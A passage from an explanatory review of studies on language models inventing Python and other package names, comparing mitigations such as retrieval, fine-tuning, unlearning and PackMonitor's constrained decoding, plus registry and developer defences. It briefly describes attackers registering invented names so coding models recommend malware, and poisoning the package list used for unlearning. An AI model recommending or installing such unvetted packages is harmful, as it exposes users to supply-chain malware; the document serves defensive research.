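All four models invented more packages as the temperature rose. For the two OpenAI models, the hallucination rate rose slightly between 0 and 1 and steeply between 1 and 2, the maximum, where it reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at that setting they named more invented packages than real ones. Since most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default, an ordinary user of the OpenAI models would gain little by lowering the temperature.

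Three other settings remove unlikely words from the model's options. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely words. Top-p keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. Min-p drops any word whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top word's. With these settings, hallucination rates rose by 1.16% on average, which suggests that models don't invent packages by occasionally picking an improbable word.

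This fits the repetition test and the authors' finding that an invented name is often the model's most likely answer. High temperatures add more errors by making improbable words more common. However, the test of the three settings may have been unable to show a benefit. If the authors asked for package names at a temperature of 0.01, as in the main experiment, the models would rarely have picked an unlikely word anyway.

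### Can models spot their own inventions?

Spracklen et al. also gave the four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models classified their own invented names with more than 75% accuracy. CodeLlama did worse because it classified most names as valid.

Asking a model to check its own package names produces many false warnings when few of the names are invented. GPT-4 Turbo did best on its own names, with precision and recall of 0.89. Suppose it judges 89% of both real and invented names correctly. In the main Python test, about 36 of every 1,000 packages it named were invented. It would catch 32 of those but also reject 106 of the 964 real packages, so about three-quarters of its warnings would be false.

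### The study's three mitigations

Spracklen and colleagues tested three ways to reduce hallucinations in DeepSeek 6.7B, one of the better open models in the study, and CodeLlama 7B, one of the worst.

The first method was retrieval, which gives the model relevant information along with the question. For each of the 20,000 most popular Python packages, the authors had Llama-2 write five questions that the package could help answer. After removing duplicates, they had 65,000 statements of the form "Package X could answer questions about Y". For each coding request, a search program found the five statements closest in meaning and added them to the prompt, but the model could still name other packages.

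In self-refinement, the model named packages and then judged whether each was valid. If it rejected one, it was told not to use that package and answered again, repeating this up to five times.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Spracklen et al. took the package lists that models had produced in the main experiment, removed the invented names, and fine-tuned the two models on the remaining 560,000 valid answers.

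| Model | No mitigation | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning brought DeepSeek's hallucination rate below GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, and adding the other two methods reduced it only slightly more. Self-refinement barely reduced CodeLlama's rate, as expected for a model that classifies most package names as valid. The fine-tuning results may overstate the benefit, because the training answers came from the main experiment and the authors don't mention setting aside any prompts for testing.

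Fine-tuning also made the models worse at writing code. On HumanEval, which measures the share of small programming problems a model solves correctly, DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%.

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the mitigations as reducing hallucinations "while maintaining code quality". That is wrong for fine-tuning, the most effective one, which halved DeepSeek's HumanEval score. The authors call this loss significant in the body of the paper. They point out that the fine-tuned scores are comparable to those of models such as Mistral 7B, but this is little help to someone who chose DeepSeek because it was better. Retrieval and self-refinement leave the model unchanged, so they may well preserve code quality, but the authors report HumanEval scores only for fine-tuning.

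In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later ran HumanEval on the fine-tuned models that Spracklen et al. had released and found a larger loss for CodeLlama. Its score fell from 18.3% to 4.3%, and DeepSeek's fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. The fine-tuned models also often failed to follow instructions about answer format. Training on hundreds of thousands of bare package lists could plausibly have this effect.

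### Retraining with less damage

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, published in May 2026, Spracklen and colleagues tried to remove invented package names without this damage. Their method, adaptive unlearning, trains a model on its own answers. The model writes code and names the packages it needs, and a program checks each name against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of new answers, the model rewords the prompt and the process continues. The rewording is meant to teach the model to avoid invented names in general, instead of only correcting particular answers.

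The researchers trained two DeepSeek models on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many hallucinated packages. They compared the method with three existing ways to make a model forget something. Gradient ascent trains directly against the unwanted text. Negative preference optimization also trains against it, but more gently and stably. Partial model collapse repeatedly trains a model on a selection of its own answers until the unwanted ones disappear. The coding score below is an average over four tests, including HumanEval.

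| Method | 7B: hallucination rate | 7B: coding score | 16B: hallucination rate | 16B: coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95 | 13.75% | 77.35 |
| Negative preference optimization | 14.17% | 66.07 | 17.58% | 76.17 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.84% | 51.65 | 16.66% | 67.82 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

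Spracklen et al.'s headline result, an 88% reduction in hallucinations with no loss of coding ability, applies to the smaller model. The larger one lost about four points on the coding tests. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's hallucination rate with almost no loss on those tests, so the better choice for that model depends on how much coding ability one is willing to give up.

The test was also small. It used 40 prompts, all rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so it shows that the improvement holds when prompts are reworded but not that it extends to new tasks. The paper does not compare the method with retrieval or with the original study's fine-tuning.

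Adaptive unlearning also has the same weakness as existence checks, because it relies on the registry to label names. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, training will treat the name as valid and make the model recommend it more often. The authors call this "oracle poisoning" and say the list used in training must first be audited for such names.

Defences that look strong when models answer direct questions about packages, as in the original study, may do much less when models write code. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) located the parts of three open models that most influenced the choice between real and invented names, and trained small additions to those parts on package recommendations. This cut the hallucination rate by 65.4% on new requests for package recommendations and by 34.0%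 on requests for install commands, but by only 12.8% in code generation.

### Seven defences without retraining

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that need no retraining, using their eight small models and four programming languages. The averages below weight all 32 model-language combinations equally.

| Defence | How it works | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 | 29.7% |
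| Retrieval | Adds related packages from the registry to the prompt | 18.1% |
| Self-refinement | The model checks and revises its answer | 25.6% |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the likeliest next word | 25.6% |
| Nudging | A second model supplies words when the first is unsure | 26.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours words that a stronger model prefers more than a weaker one does | 29.8% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies DoLa's comparison only at selected points | 33.8% |
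| DoLa | Compares the predictions of a model's early and late layers | 38.0% |

Retrieval reduced package hallucinations the most overall, but in JavaScript it raised the hallucination rate for seven of the eight models, with an average increase of 12.7 percentage points across all eight. The authors suspect the npm search index or the way they set up the search, but did not establish the cause. In the other three languages, retrieval helped every model except Mistral 7B in Rust. It is therefore worth testing retrieval separately for each language.

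The average result for greedy decoding may contain an error. For two of the models, DeepSeek 6.7B and Llama 8B, the reported rates with greedy decoding and ordinary sampling are identical in all four languages, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by recommending fewer or less useful packages, so Djire et al. measured how well each model's recommendations matched packages suited to the task. Greedy decoding scored highest on this measure, and they consider it the best compromise between usefulness and accuracy.

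When prompts already contained an invented package name, either retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest hallucination rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. Retrieval cut Gemma 4B's rate in Python from 77.2% to 11.4%, but even with the best defence, DeepSeek 1.3B's rate in Ruby was 87.2%. Methods that only change how the model picks words give it no evidence that a name in the prompt is false.

### Restricting the names a model can write

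PackMonitor, first released in February 2026, prevents a model from writing an unlisted name after `pip install`. Once it detects an install command in the model's output, it compares each possible continuation with a list of 706,618 PyPI packages and gives zero probability to any that can't lead to a listed name. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry on the list. For example, the model could not write `google-protobuf`, an invented name for the package that provides Google's Protocol Buffers.

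Liu, Liu and colleagues report a hallucination rate of zero for all five open models they tested. This follows from the design, since the program permits only listed package names and the test counts only unlisted names as hallucinations. Responses took 7% to 28% longer. HumanEval scores did not change, as expected, because HumanEval asks for short functions and the program acts only on install commands.

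PackMonitor doesn't solve the problem of attackers registering hallucinated names. If its list of allowed names comes straight from PyPI, an attacker's package will be added at the next update. An older list would exclude recently registered malicious packages, but also legitimate new ones. The developers also allow custom lists, so an organization could restrict the model to packages it has vetted, but the protection against malicious packages would then come from the vetting.

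Forcing a model to write a real package name also doesn't ensure that the package is the right one. A model that starts writing an invented name may end up with an unrelated package whose name starts the same way. Spracklen et al. checked that the models still recommended a similar number of packages, but not whether those packages suited the task. They also didn't test requirements lists, configuration files or coding agents, which are other common ways for a package name to reach an installer.

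### What developers and registries can do

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, advises developers to give coding assistants standing instructions about security. Its guide (OpenSSF, 2025) covers package safety and recommends keeping the instructions concise, specific and actionable. Balter and Wheeler (2025), in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, explain that assistants can confidently give wrong answers and that bad prompts make insecure results more likely.

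*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) reports, however, that simply telling a model not to invent packages may not work well. Having the model list the packages in its code, check whether each existed, and then rewrite the code using only the confirmed ones did reduce the hallucination rate, without greatly reducing the number of packages.

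In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen and colleagues recommend that a person check every new package before anyone installs it. They also recommend recording a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each package file so that the installer rejects a file that has changed. This protects against later tampering but not against a package that was malicious from the start, because the recorded hash would match the malware. Many companies keep an internal registry of vetted packages, which the authors call a great practice but only as good as the vetting.

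Coding agents can install packages without waiting for a person, so the check has to run automatically. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a paper about attacks on such agents, describes a program that inspects each `pip install` command before it runs and flags, among other things, packages first published less than 30 days ago. Unlike an existence check, this can catch a newly registered malicious package, though an attacker can get around it by registering the name and waiting 30 days.

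People who run small models on their own computers often lack a stronger model to check the answers. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) argues that their defences must therefore run locally too. One step in the paper's tool matches import names to package names, which avoids some false alarms.

If registries know which package names models invent, they can block those names before attackers register them, much as npm holds some former malware names with placeholders. Spracklen and colleagues kept their full list private so that attackers couldn't use it, but offered to share it with verified researchers. Any such list would need regular updates, because new models may invent different names.
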